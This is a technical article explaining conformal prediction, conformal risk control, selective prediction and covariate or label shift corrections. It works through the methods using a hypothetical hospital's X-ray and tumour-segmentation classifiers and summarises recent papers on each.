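| 1,000 | 901st score | 90.0% | 0.9 points | under 0.001% |

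Advocates of conformal prediction often mention that its guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) object that this argument effectively relies on frequent recalibration with fresh data, which they consider infeasible in a clinic. They tested a classifier that sorts microscope images of the colon into nine tissue types. With 10 calibration images, 19% of the calibrations led to coverage below 85%, almost exactly the share expected under the Beta distribution. With 200 images, almost none did.

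People disagree about what to infer from the mathematics here, not about the mathematics itself. The objection matters little for a hospital with 1,000 cases, but it would matter again if the hospital wanted separate thresholds for ten groups of patients and had about 100 cases for each.

Engineers face the same problem when they replace slow simulations with learned models and need error bounds for each region of an aircraft. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) calculate that with 100 calibration cases and a 90% target, about 46% of conformal predictors have a true coverage below 90%, and about 10% have one below 86%. With 1,000 cases, the share below 90% would be 48%, because the distribution of coverage is centred close to the target at every sample size. But a larger sample makes the shortfalls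 smaller, and with 1,000 cases the chance of coverage below 86% is less than one in 5,000.

Their remedy is to use the Beta distribution to find the lowest threshold that gives a chosen minimum coverage with a chosen confidence. For at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence, the hospital would use the 916th score instead of the 901st. This leaves 84 calibration cases outside their sets, the same number of errors that the exact binomial check allowed, because the calculations are the same. Average coverage rises to 91.5%, so the sets grow only a little. With 100 cases, the hospital would need the 96th score, average coverage would rise to 95%, and the sets could become much longer. With fewer than 29 cases, no score is high enough to give this guarantee.

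Vovk had derived a guarantee of this kind in 2012. Kladny and colleagues consider it informative only for very large calibration sets, while Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues recommend theirs for small ones. The disagreement is smaller than it looks. With 100 cases and the standard threshold, the hospital can claim only about 85% coverage with 95% confidence. If it raises the threshold, it can claim 90%, but its prediction sets will be longer. The usual statement of the guarantee mentions neither of these effects of a small sample.

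### Coverage on average and coverage for each patient

Even with unlimited calibration data, the guarantee would still be an average over patients. Suppose that 80% of the hospital's X-rays are routine and 20% come from emergencies, and that the sets contain the true diagnosis for 94% of the routine cases but only 74% of the emergencies. The average is

0.8 · 94% + 0.2 · 74% = 90%

so the hospital meets its target, yet more than half of all errors fall on the emergency patients. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) found the problem in real images from dermatology and histopathology. They report in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* that the sets were unreliable for individual classes and for groups of patients.

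Doctors would prefer conditional coverage for every single patient:

P(Y is in C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α, for every input x

Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014 proved that if a method guaranteed the chosen coverage rate at each individual input, for every possible distribution, its prediction intervals would have infinite expected length at almost every input that has zero probability of recurring exactly.

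Here is a sketch of the argument. Suppose a method predicts an interval for how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, and guarantees in any population that the interval is right at least 90% of the time for patients with the exact measurements x. Imagine a second population that differs from the real one only in patients extremely close to x, for whom the drug has an arbitrary effect y. These patients are so rare that a calibration sample will almost certainly contain none, so the method returns the same interval for x in both populations. The interval must contain y at least 90% of the time in the second population, and therefore in the real one too. Since y could be any number, the interval must contain each number at least 90% of the time, which makes its expected length infinite. By the same reasoning, a method that predicts a set of diagnoses would have to include each diagnosis,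 however implausible, in at least 90% of its sets.

The argument depends on the second population being possible. If we assume that similar patients respond similarly, that population is impossible, and under smoothness assumptions like this, some methods achieve conditional coverage as the sample grows without limit. But the hospital would then be relying on an assumption it cannot confirm with 1,000 cases.

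Weakening the requirement does not help much. Suppose the hospital asks for 90% coverage only in groups that make up at least a tenth of its patients. A crude solution is to raise overall coverage to 99%. Errors would then affect 1% of patients, so even if all of them belonged to one such group, that group's error rate would be at most 10%. But with 1,000 cases, the hospital would have to use the 991st score, which makes the sets much longer. Barber and colleagues prove that essentially no method does better if the guarantee has to hold for every distribution and every group of that size. These groups include arbitrary collections of patients who have nothing in common, which few hospitals care about.

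### Guarantees for chosen groups

If the hospital names its groups in advance, it can easily solve the problem by running the procedure separately for each group. With 200 emergencies and 800 routine cases in the calibration data, the emergency threshold is the 181st of 200 scores and the routine threshold is the 721st of 800. Both groups then have at least 90% coverage on average over calibration samples. Emergency patients get longer sets and routine patients shorter ones because the emergency images are harder to classify.

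A hospital may also want 90% coverage for each disease, among the patients who have it. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a method that gives each candidate diagnosis its own threshold, computed from the calibration patients who had that disease. A rare disease may have too few calibration patients to set a threshold. If only eight of the 1,000 patients had a pneumothorax, for example, "pneumothorax" would have to appear in every set.

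Groups often overlap; for example, some emergency patients are also over 75. Splitting the data into every combination of traits soon leaves too few cases in each. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (Lee and Ren, 2025) summarises a solution by Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès. They make the threshold a formula, such as a base value plus one amount for emergencies and another for patients over 75. Quantile regression fits these amounts to the calibration scores so that about 90% of the scores in each group are at or below the threshold. For any finite list of groups, the method guarantees at least 90% coverage in each. For richer families of groups, the three researchers could only bound the error.

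Lee and Ren instead treat the error rate as a quantity that varies from patient to patient, smooth it over similar patients, and bound its root mean square rather than its mean, which penalises uneven coverage. In the example above, the error rates are 6% for routine cases and 26% for emergencies. Their mean is 10%, but their root mean square is 12.8%, so a hospital with a limit of 10% on the root mean square would have to enlarge its sets. The guarantee holds for any distribution and sample size. It still allows a small group to have a high error rate, but not as high as a bound on the mean allows.

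### Finding the patients whom the sets fail

A hospital may not know which patient groups to specify. Comparing coverage across groups of test cases requires many cases per group, and the result depends on how the groups are defined. Searching for the group with the worst coverage is no more reliable, because with limited data some group will appear to have low coverage by chance.

In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) carry out the check by training a second classifier to predict, from the input alone, whether the prediction set will contain the true answer. If coverage is 90% for every patient, no classifier can do better than predicting 0.90 every time. If one does better on cases it was not trained on, coverage must be uneven. The comparison uses a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. In the example with emergencies,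 predicting 0.90 for everyone gives an expected Brier score of 0.09. Predicting 0.94 for routine cases and 0.74 for emergencies lowers it to 0.0836. The difference, 0.0064, equals the mean squared gap between each patient's coverage and 90%.

An imperfect second classifier detects only part of the unevenness, so the measured gap is a lower bound on the true gap, apart from sampling noise. A large gap is good evidence of a problem, but a gap near zero may only mean that the second classifier was too weak or had too few cases to learn from.

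### Do prediction sets help people decide?

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), by Jessica Hullman and colleagues, argues that a set with guaranteed coverage does not tell the doctor what to do. Given calibrated probabilities and a loss for each possible mistake, decision theory identifies the best action as the one with the lowest expected loss, but it does not define the best way to use a prediction set. At the threshold of 0.85, an image with 0.70 for pneumonia and 0.20 for heart failure gets the same set as an image with these numbers reversed, although the doctor might treat the two patients differently. Readers may also think the 90% applies to the individual patient. A set with one diagnosis and a set with five both carry the label "90%", but their true coverage can differ. Coverage also treats every omission as equally serious, a limitation that methods for bounding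 other losses remove.

When a medical image has only two possible classifications, a set that contains both shows the doctor only that the model is uncertain. Mehrtens and colleagues conclude that conformal prediction has limited practical value in tasks with few classes. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared the sets from three conformal methods with the labels several experts gave each image. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included classes that the experts considered unlikely.

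Experiments with people have nonetheless found benefits. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 450 participants, who identified objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, emotions in online comments, or types of names in Wikipedia sentences. A third had no help, a third saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw a conformal set with about the same coverage. In all three tasks, people with conformal sets were more accurate than people with the three most likely answers, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with the three most likely answers.

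The benefit came mainly from short sets. The conformal sets had between 1.7 and 2.5 answers on average, and they helped most when they contained only one. With a less efficient version that produced longer sets, accuracy on the emotions task fell to 56.9%. Conformal sets did not consistently make people faster. In two of the three tasks, the model's top answer alone was more accurate than people with any form of help (67.2% for emotions). The trial shows that conformal sets are better than fixed lists, but it does not show whether they are better than a calibrated probability, because participants never saw the model's probabilities.

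Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) made a comparison closer to that one in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. Their 600 participants labelled photographs from 1,000 categories. They had either no help, the model's top answer with its probability, its top ten answers with their probabilities, or a conformal set. The probabilities were the model's own and were well calibrated on ordinary photographs. On those photographs, conformal sets were no better than the other displays and sometimes worse. On photographs the researchers had distorted with blur, snow or frost, people with conformal sets were slightly more accurate.

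The coverage guarantee does not apply to distorted images, although weighted and adaptive versions of conformal prediction exist for some changes in the data. The sets still did well because they grew, averaging about 17 labels on the easier distorted images and 61 on the harder ones. Jessica Hullman, who took part in the study, wrote in a blog post that they contained the right answer for more than 80% of the distorted images, compared with 70% for the top ten answers and 43% for the top one. This advantage may not carry over to a hospital, because a radiologist would be unlikely to read a list of 61 diagnoses.

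Another way to use a set is to make people choose from it. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested this with 2,751 participants. Those who had to pick a label from the set were more accurate than those who could also pick one outside it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) explains why. People who could pick any label sometimes found the right answer outside the set, but more often they chose a wrong answer even though the right one was in the set.

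This may not hold for specialists, since a radiologist has more reason to overrule a model than a volunteer labelling everyday photographs does. Requiring doctors to choose from the set also guarantees an error whenever the set omits the true diagnosis, so with 90% coverage at least about 10% of patients would get a wrong diagnosis. Raising the coverage reduces these errors but lengthens the sets, and people choose less accurately from longer lists. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez's algorithm therefore tries different coverage levels on real users and keeps the one with the highest accuracy. It learns quickly because it assumes that a person who picks the right answer from a set would also have picked it from any smaller set that still contained it, so each answer helps evaluate several levels.

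## Bounds on other errors, and rules for when to abstain

Coverage counts each prediction as either right or wrong. A program that outlines tumours on a scan almost always misses a few pixels, so a doctor will want to know what share of the tumour it misses. Risk control methods can bound the expected value of this share, or of any other loss the user chooses. Like conformal prediction, they do not change the model and use calibration data to set a threshold.

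### Setting the threshold

Suppose the hospital also has a program that gives every pixel of an X-ray a probability of belonging to a tumour, and marks the pixels at or above some threshold. Radiologists have outlined the tumours on 1,000 calibration images. The loss for a patient is the share of tumour pixels that the program leaves unmarked. Lowering the threshold marks more pixels, including healthy ones, so it can reduce this loss but never increase it. A threshold of zero marks the whole image, so the loss is zero.

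Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule for every loss that can only fall as the threshold grows more cautious. Let B be the largest possible loss and R̂ the average loss on the n calibration cases. Choose the least cautious threshold with

R̂ ≤ α − (B − α)/n

For the hospital, B = 1, α = 0.1 and n = 1,000, so the limit is 0.1 − 0.9/1,000 = 0.0991. If the cases are exchangeable, the expected loss on the next patient is then at most 10%.

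The proof resembles the one for coverage. If the hospital already knew the new patient's tumour outline, it could choose the least cautious threshold at which the average loss over all 1,001 patients was at most 10%. The new patient is equally likely to be any of the 1,001, so the expected loss would be at most 10%. The hospital doesn't know the outline, so it assumes the new patient's loss is 1, the worst possible. This can only make the threshold more cautious, which cannot raise the loss. When the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the rule allows 99 errors in 1,000, which gives the same threshold as ordinary conformal prediction, the 901st score.

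Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on images of gut polyps, with 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for testing. Over 1,000 random splits, the average share of polyp pixels missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. This average can hide large differences between patients, since the program may miss much of the target in some images and almost nothing in others (Luo and Zhou, 2025, *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation*).

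### Testing thresholds as hypotheses

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a high-probability guarantee for any bounded loss, but it needs independent draws from one distribution.

1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each one, set up the hypothesis that its true risk is above α.
3. Calculate a p-value, which limits how likely an average loss as low as the measured one would be if that hypothesis were true.
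4. Keep the thresholds with p-values so small that the chance of keeping even one bad threshold is at most δ.

The simplest p-value comes from Hoeffding's inequality and equals exp(−2n(α − R̂)²) when R̂ is below α. With a single candidate, the threshold passes if this is at most δ, which means

R̂ ≤ α − √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

For n = 1,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.061. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the losses, so it allows for the widest possible spread. *Learn then Test* uses the sharper Hoeffding–Bentkus inequality, which accounts for the fact that losses between 0 and 1 cannot vary much when their average is low.

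| Method, for n = 1,000 and α = 0.1 | Highest average loss allowed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 0.099 | On average over calibration samples |
| Exact binomial test (losses of 0 or 1 only) | 0.084 | In 95% of calibration samples |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus, one threshold | 0.080 | In 95% of calibration samples |
| Hoeffding, one threshold | 0.061 | In 95% of calibration samples |
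| Hoeffding, 100 thresholds, δ split equally | 0.038 | In 95% of calibration samples |

Splitting δ equally among the candidates, known as the Bonferroni correction, makes the test much stricter. Fixed-sequence testing avoids this. The hospital orders the thresholds in advance, usually from most to least cautious, tests each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. It can accept a bad threshold only if it accepts the first bad one in the sequence, which happens with probability at most δ.

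The hospital may then use any threshold that passed, even if it chooses among them by looking at the same data. It can also bound several risks at once, such as the share of tumour missed and the share of marked tissue that is healthy, by keeping only the thresholds that pass for every one. The guarantee covers one round of testing, so a hospital that wants to repeat the test as new cases arrive needs an anytime-valid version of it.

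### What the stricter limit buys

Conformal risk control gives only a marginal guarantee, so a particular hospital's risk may well be above 10%. If the risks measured in the polyp experiment were roughly normally distributed, about 45% of the splits exceeded 10%, although some of that variation came from the limited number of test images. A company that calibrates its software separately at hundreds of hospitals might accept a marginal guarantee, because risks above and below 10% would largely average out across its customers. A single hospital has more reason to want Learn then Test's high-probability guarantee.

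A stricter guarantee leads to more false alarms or requires more calibration data. In *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation*, Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer (2026) set thresholds for a network that outlines organs on CT scans, aiming to miss at most 10% of each organ on average. With 25 calibration scans, conformal risk control met this target, but for the worst organ, the network missed more than 10% in 17.4% of individual scans. A high-probability bound that adapts to the variation in the losses reduced this to 1.0%.

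Neither guarantee applies to individual scans. The improvement is a side effect of more cautious thresholds. The comparison also somewhat favours the stricter method, which produced meaningful thresholds for six organs, compared with nine for conformal risk control. With only 25 scans, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound was too strict. For five of the six easiest organs, it set thresholds so low that at least 99% of the marked volume lay outside the organ. Adhikary and colleagues needed 10 to 15 scans to get a usable threshold for those six organs with conformal risk control, 25 with the adaptive bound and 30 to 40 with Hoeffding–Bentkus.

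### Tumours that no threshold recovers

Both methods assume that some threshold is safe enough. *What Can Conformal Risk Control Certify for PET/CT Tumour Segmentation?*, a study in the *Proceedings of the Fifteenth Symposium on Conformal and Probabilistic Prediction with Applications* (2026), reports a case where none was. It used one network's outputs for 900 scans, with α and δ both set to 0.1. One of the two losses it tried to bound was 1 if the network missed a lesion and 0 otherwise. Even at the lowest threshold tried, this loss averaged 0.177 on the calibration scans that contained lesions, so no threshold passed. The network had assigned almost no probability to any part of some lesions, so lowering the threshold could not recover them.

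The other loss was the share of tumour volume missed, and the study did find a threshold that kept this below 10%. That result depends on counting patients without lesions as having zero loss. If half of all patients had no lesions, a 10% average over everyone would allow a 20% average among those with lesions. A hospital that cares about missed lesions could not rely on the bound for volume, since a small lesion can be missed entirely while adding little to the missed volume.

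A threshold can also select which parts of an outline a person should check. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) leaves the outline unchanged and bounds the share of its errors that are not flagged. It calibrates separately for pixels near the predicted edge and pixels further away.

### When more caution can raise the loss

Some useful losses can rise as the threshold becomes stricter. Suppose a language model answers a medical question with one false claim, which has a confidence score of 0.9, and three true claims, which have scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. A filter deletes every claim that scores below a threshold, and the loss is the false discovery rate, the share of the remaining claims that are false. The loss is 1/4 at a threshold of 0.5, 1/3 at 0.65, 1/2 at 0.75 and 1 at 0.85. It drops to 0 at 0.95, when no claims are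 left.

Conformal risk control can fail for such losses because it may choose a threshold that met the limit only by chance, just as developers who try many versions of a classifier may release one that tested well by chance. If 100 thresholds each have a true error rate of 12% and err independently, the chance that at least one meets the limit of 0.0991 on 1,000 cases is nearly 90%.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) bounds the resulting error. With m candidate thresholds and n independent cases, the expected loss exceeds α by at most an amount of order √(ln m / n), provided that the most cautious threshold has a true risk of at most α. For 1,000 cases and 100 thresholds, this amount is 0.056, so the hospital would have to set α to 4.4% to guarantee an expected loss of at most 10%. That gives nearly the same limit as Learn then Test with δ split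 among 100 thresholds, but the guarantee holds only on average. The paper also proves that, for the standard rule, no bound can shrink faster than √(ln m / n) in the worst case.

Real losses are usually better behaved than the worst case, because neighbouring thresholds give similar results. Two papers from 2026 use this fact by measuring *stability*, or how much the outcome changes if one calibration case changes. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) proves that the expected loss exceeds α by at most β, the average increase in loss when the rule chooses its threshold without seeing the test case. For the false discovery rate in polyp images, with 500 calibration cases, resampling the calibration data gave a negligible estimate for β of about 0.00007. There is no proof yet that such estimates are reliable.

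Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, change the rule itself. Their generalised conformal risk control (gCRC) starts at the most cautious threshold and moves towards less cautious ones for as long as the average loss stays within the usual limit. It stops before the first violation, so a lucky result further along cannot affect the choice. The expected loss is then at most

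α + K·ε

K is the maximum change in the loss per unit change in the threshold, and ε is the average shift in the chosen threshold when one calibration case replaces another. With K = 2 and ε = 0.001, the expected loss would be at most 10.2%. Most of the paper applies a similar idea to an agent that gradually departs from a safe policy.

### Filtering claims in language model answers

Mohri and Hashimoto applied conformal prediction to this kind of filter in 2024. Their loss is 1 if any remaining claim is false and 0 otherwise. Deleting more claims can never raise this loss, so the standard method applies and guarantees that at most a share α of filtered answers contain a false claim. This target is hard to meet for long answers. If an answer has ten claims, each true with probability 0.95 independently of the others, about 40% of such answers contain at least one false claim. Bringing this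 below 10% would require each claim to be true with probability of about 0.99.

A bound on the false discovery rate is easier to meet but gives a weaker guarantee. At a level of 10%, an answer with ten claims may contain one false claim on average, and in medicine one false claim about a dose can cause harm.

Prinster and colleagues tested gCRC with this loss on MedLFQA, a collection of nearly 5,000 medical questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo had written the answers, GPT-4o had split them into single claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo had compared each claim with a reference answer. The researchers used 70% of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing, with 25 random splits and 20 target false discovery rates from 0.5% to 10%. gCRC kept the average rate over the splits at or below every target. It also retained at least as many true claims as Learn then Test or an earlier variant of conformal risk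 control, and often many more.

The earlier variant replaces each answer's loss at a given threshold with the worst loss at that or any more cautious threshold. For the answer with four claims, this worst loss is 1 at every threshold up to 0.9, so the variant deletes far more claims than necessary. Learn then Test also deletes more, but its stronger guarantee justifies the lower recall.

The experiment is good evidence that gCRC works on these data, but the theorem does not really explain why, because the false discovery rate of an answer jumps whenever the threshold passes a claim's score, which leaves no useful value of K. GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled which claims were false, so the 10% is relative to its labels and not a doctor's. An answer with no claims left also counts as having no false ones, so any such bound has to be reported with the share of true claims retained.

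### Answering only when confident

In *selective prediction*, a classifier gives its top diagnosis only if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise leaves the case to a person. The hospital wants at most 10% errors among the patients for whom the classifier gives an answer. Suppose the 1,000 calibration cases came out like this (the numbers are invented):

| Confidence threshold | Patients answered | Errors | Error rate | Most errors allowed for 95% confidence |
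|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 | 12 | 4% | 21 |
| 0.8 | 500 | 30 | 6% | 38 |
| 0.7 | 700 | 63 | 9% | 56 |
| 0.6 | 800 | 96 | 12% | 65 |
| None | 1,000 | 180 | 18% | 84 |

Raising the threshold does not always lower the error rate, since a slightly higher threshold may exclude only correct answers. Angelopoulos treats the problem as one of risk control, assigning a loss of 0 to a right answer, 1 to a wrong answer and α to an abstention. The expected loss is at most α exactly when the error rate among answered cases is at most α. The simple rule is to take the lowest threshold at which the average loss meets the target. In the table, that threshold is 0.7, and the classifier gives an answer for 70% of patients.

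This rule is only approximately valid. If the expected loss exceeds α by β, the error rate among answered cases can exceed α by β divided by the share of cases answered. The paper leaves out this division, which matters little when the classifier answers most cases. One test used ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90%. The estimate of β was 0.006. The simple rule's accuracy was just below 90%, and correcting for β raised it to just above 90%. Learn then Test was much more conservative, so it answered fewer cases.

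The hospital can apply Learn then Test by running the exact binomial check on the answered cases, starting at the highest threshold. The last column of the table shows the most errors allowed at each threshold. The thresholds 0.9 and 0.8 pass, and 0.7 fails with 63 errors against a limit of 56. The classifier therefore uses 0.8 and answers for only half the patients, but the hospital can state with 95% confidence that at most 10% of those answers are wrong.

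Neither bound limits how often the classifier abstains. A classifier that answered for only 29 of the 1,000 patients, all correctly, would pass the same test while leaving 97% of the patients to radiologists. The bound also gives no information about which patients get an answer. In the table, the 500 patients below the threshold of 0.8 account for 150 of the 180 errors, so the radiologists receive the harder half of the cases. If emergencies are harder to classify, the classifier may abstain on most of them. A claim about selective accuracy should therefore include the share of cases answered, preferably for each important group.

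When there are only two possible answers, conformal prediction can resemble selective prediction, because a prediction set that contains both amounts to an abstention. TRUECAM, a framework for distinguishing subtypes of lung cancer on microscope slides, combines conformal prediction with one filter for slides outside the model's scope and another for ambiguous regions. The conformal coverage guarantee applies to all patients, not just those who get a single answer. Suppose there are two subtypes, coverage is 90%, no set is empty, and 40% of patients get a single subtype. A set with both subtypes is never wrong, so all the errors fall on that 40%, and a quarter of the single answers are wrong. A hospital that acts on single answers should bound the error rate of those answers directly.

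### Bounds that need no held-out data

All these methods use labelled cases that the model has not seen. *PAC-Bayes bounds*, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, use the training cases themselves. They apply to a randomised classifier, which draws its weights afresh from a distribution Q for each prediction. Before seeing the data, the developer chooses another distribution over the weights, P. Training may then produce any Q. With probability at least 1 − δ over n independent training cases,

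R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

R(Q) is the true risk and R̂(Q) is the average loss on the training cases. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved Q from P. Memorising the training cases usually requires moving Q far from P, so the resulting low training error comes with a large penalty.

With 50,000 training cases and δ = 0.05, the penalty is about 1 percentage point if Q equals P. If the divergence is 5,000, which is realistic for a neural network, the penalty is 22 points. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy used a sharper version of the formula for a network that sorted handwritten digits into two groups. Their bound on the error rate was 16%, at a time when most earlier bounds for neural networks exceeded 100%. The network's error rate on the 10,000 standard test images was about 3%, and the exact binomial calculation on those images would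 have given a bound of just under 4%.

PAC-Bayes bounds are usually looser than bounds from held-out data because they have to hold for every Q that training might have produced. A held-out check covers only one finished model, so its bound has no divergence term. Developers can reduce the divergence by choosing P with part of the training data, but then only the remaining cases count towards n, and those cases play much the same role as held-out data. PAC-Bayes bounds are most useful when labelled cases are too scarce to set any aside, or as a quantity to minimise during training. They also assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, so a hospital that buys a classifier trained elsewhere would still need local cases to check it.

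## What happens when the data change after calibration

In the example of routine X-rays and emergencies, coverage rates of 94% and 74% averaged 90% because emergencies made up 20% of cases. If a neighbouring emergency department closes and emergencies rise to 50% of cases, coverage becomes

0.5 · 94% + 0.5 · 74% = 84%

The model is the same and does as well on each kind of patient as before, but the share of patients whose set omits the true diagnosis has risen from 10% to 16%. Separate thresholds for the two groups would have prevented this, because coverage would be 90% in each group and therefore in any mix of them. But a hospital can set such thresholds only for groups it thought of in advance.

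### Three kinds of shift

*Covariate shift* changes how often each kind of input occurs, but not the probability of each diagnosis given the input. The rise in emergencies is an example if the input records whether the patient is an emergency and emergency patients with a given image have each disease as often as before.

*Label shift* changes how common each diagnosis is, but not what each disease looks like. In a bad winter, the share of patients with pneumonia might rise from 30% to 45%, while their X-rays look the same as before. An ambiguous shadow is then more likely to mean pneumonia than it was in summer, so this is not a covariate shift.

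*Concept shift* changes the probability of a diagnosis for a given input. This would happen if a new disease cast the same shadows as pneumonia, or if the hospital adopted a stricter definition of pneumonia.

Real changes often combine more than one kind of shift. For example, a new scanner may alter the images of some diseases more than others while the mix of patients is also changing. An agent that acts on its surroundings can also cause a shift itself.

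### Reweighting the calibration cases

Under covariate shift, the old cases are still informative but come in the wrong proportions. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) corrects the proportions with the likelihood ratio w(x), which is how common input x is among new patients divided by how common it was among the old ones. If only the share of emergencies has changed, from 20% to 50%, the ratio is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for an emergency and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for a routine case.

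1. Compute w for each calibration case and for the new patient.
2. Turn the weights of the calibration cases into shares: p_i = w(X_i) / (w(X_1) + … + w(X_n) + w(x)), where x is the new patient's input.
3. Sort the calibration scores and add up their shares, starting from the lowest score, until the sum reaches 1 − α. The score at that point is the threshold.
4. Build the prediction set from this threshold as usual. If the sum never reaches 1 − α, include every diagnosis.

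With equal weights, the method is ordinary conformal prediction. In the example, the 200 emergencies have a total weight of 500, as do the 800 routine cases, which matches the even split in the new population. Emergencies tend to have higher scores, so giving them more weight raises the threshold and returns average coverage to at least 90%. If the ratio is correct, this coverage guarantee holds for any sample size.

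Weighting makes the calibration set less informative. A common formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives 640 for these 1,000 cases, so coverage varies from one calibration sample to another about as much as it would with 640 unweighted cases. If a new patient belongs to a kind that was very rare before and is now more than about 111 times as common, the prediction set has to include every diagnosis, which makes it uninformative.

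Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aerofoils, using test sets with a deliberately different mix of inputs. Over 5,000 random splits, coverage averaged 82.2% without weights and 90.8% with weights based on the true ratio.

In practice nobody knows the true ratio, but a developer can estimate it by training a second classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. This doesn't require diagnoses for the new patients. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, the ratio is proportional to p/(1 − p), and the unknown constant cancels out in step 2. With estimated ratios, coverage on the aerofoil data was 91.0%.

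That problem had only five input variables, though. A classifier might recognise images from a new scanner almost perfectly, and values of p near 1 produce very large weights. Even on the aerofoils, one type of classifier gave a p of exactly 1 in about 2% of cases, so the researchers capped p at 0.99.

The ratio is much easier to compute if the shift comes from one simple variable. Tibshirani and colleagues imagine a hospital that, for privacy reasons, reveals only what fraction of its patients have some sensitive trait. A second hospital can compute the ratio from this fraction and its own, provided that patients with the trait are alike in both hospitals and so are patients without it.

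Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, bound the damage from a wrong ratio. For their version of weighting, the error rate exceeds the target by at most

Δ_w · Δ_s + Δ_shift + a sampling error

Δ_w is the average absolute error of the weights over the calibration population. Δ_s is half the largest difference in error rate between kinds of patient, and Δ_shift measures how far error rates have changed for patients with the same inputs. If the hospital ignored the rise in emergencies and gave every case a weight of 1, Δ_w would be 0.2 · 1.5 + 0.8 · 0.375 = 0.6. At the threshold in use, the error rates are 26% and 6%, so half the difference is 0.1. The product is 0.06, which equals the 6 points of coverage lost. The theorem uses the largest difference over all thresholds, so its bound may be higher. Under pure covariate shift, either correct weights or equal error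 rates for all kinds of patient would be enough to prevent a loss of coverage. Estimating Δ_shift requires diagnoses from the new population.

For label shift, Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same weighting method, but each case's weight is the frequency of its diagnosis in the new data divided by its frequency in the calibration data. In the winter example, a pneumonia case would get a weight of 0.45/0.30 = 1.5 and any other case 0.55/0.70 ≈ 0.79. The hospital would first have to estimate the new frequency of pneumonia. Separate thresholds for each diagnosis don't require this estimate, because coverage among pneumonia patients depends only on what pneumonia looks like.

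The coverage guarantees above hold on average over calibration samples. *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* (Almeida, Bravo and colleagues, 2025) provides a high-probability guarantee by adding weights to Learn then Test, a method that tests each threshold as a hypothesis. In experiments on image classification and simulated fraud detection, the weighted method was less conservative than rejection sampling, which discards calibration cases so that the remaining ones resemble the new data.

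The amount of calibration data such a guarantee needs depends heavily on the mathematics behind it. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) considers an example in which the ratio of a group's frequency in deployment to its frequency in calibration is about 21 for one rare group and 0.99 for everyone else. A bound that scales with the largest ratio treats 1,000 calibration cases as only 48, while the formula for effective sample size gives about 830.

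### Weights fixed in advance

If patients change gradually, a hospital may have no ratio to estimate but good reason to trust recent cases more than old ones. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, let the user choose a weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration case before seeing the data. The new patient has weight 1, and the threshold is the weighted one described above. If the cases are independent, coverage is at least

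1 − α − 2 · Σ p_i · d_i

Here p_i is case i's share of the total weight, and d_i is the total variation distance between the distribution that produced case i and the new patient's distribution. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The proof swaps the new patient with an old one. If the swap would be hard to notice, the new patient's score is almost equally likely to have any rank.

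Suppose the distribution drifts by at most 0.0001 from each patient to the next. With equal weights on 1,000 cases, the average distance is at most 0.05, and coverage could fall to 80%. If each case instead gets 99% of the weight of the next, the average distance is at most about 0.01 and coverage is at least 88%, but the effective sample size drops to about 200.

Barber and colleagues tried the method on records of electricity use in Australia. Ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed near it. If the data turn out to be exchangeable, fixed weights don't push coverage below the target, though weights that depend on the inputs, such as badly estimated likelihood ratios, could.

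The bound depends on distances that the hospital doesn't know, and it can be very loose. When emergencies rise from 20% to 50%, the distance is 0.3, so with equal weights the formula allows for a loss of up to 60 points, although the actual loss was 6. A sharper version compares the scores instead of the whole images and diagnoses, but the hospital can't know the new patients' scores until someone has diagnosed those patients.

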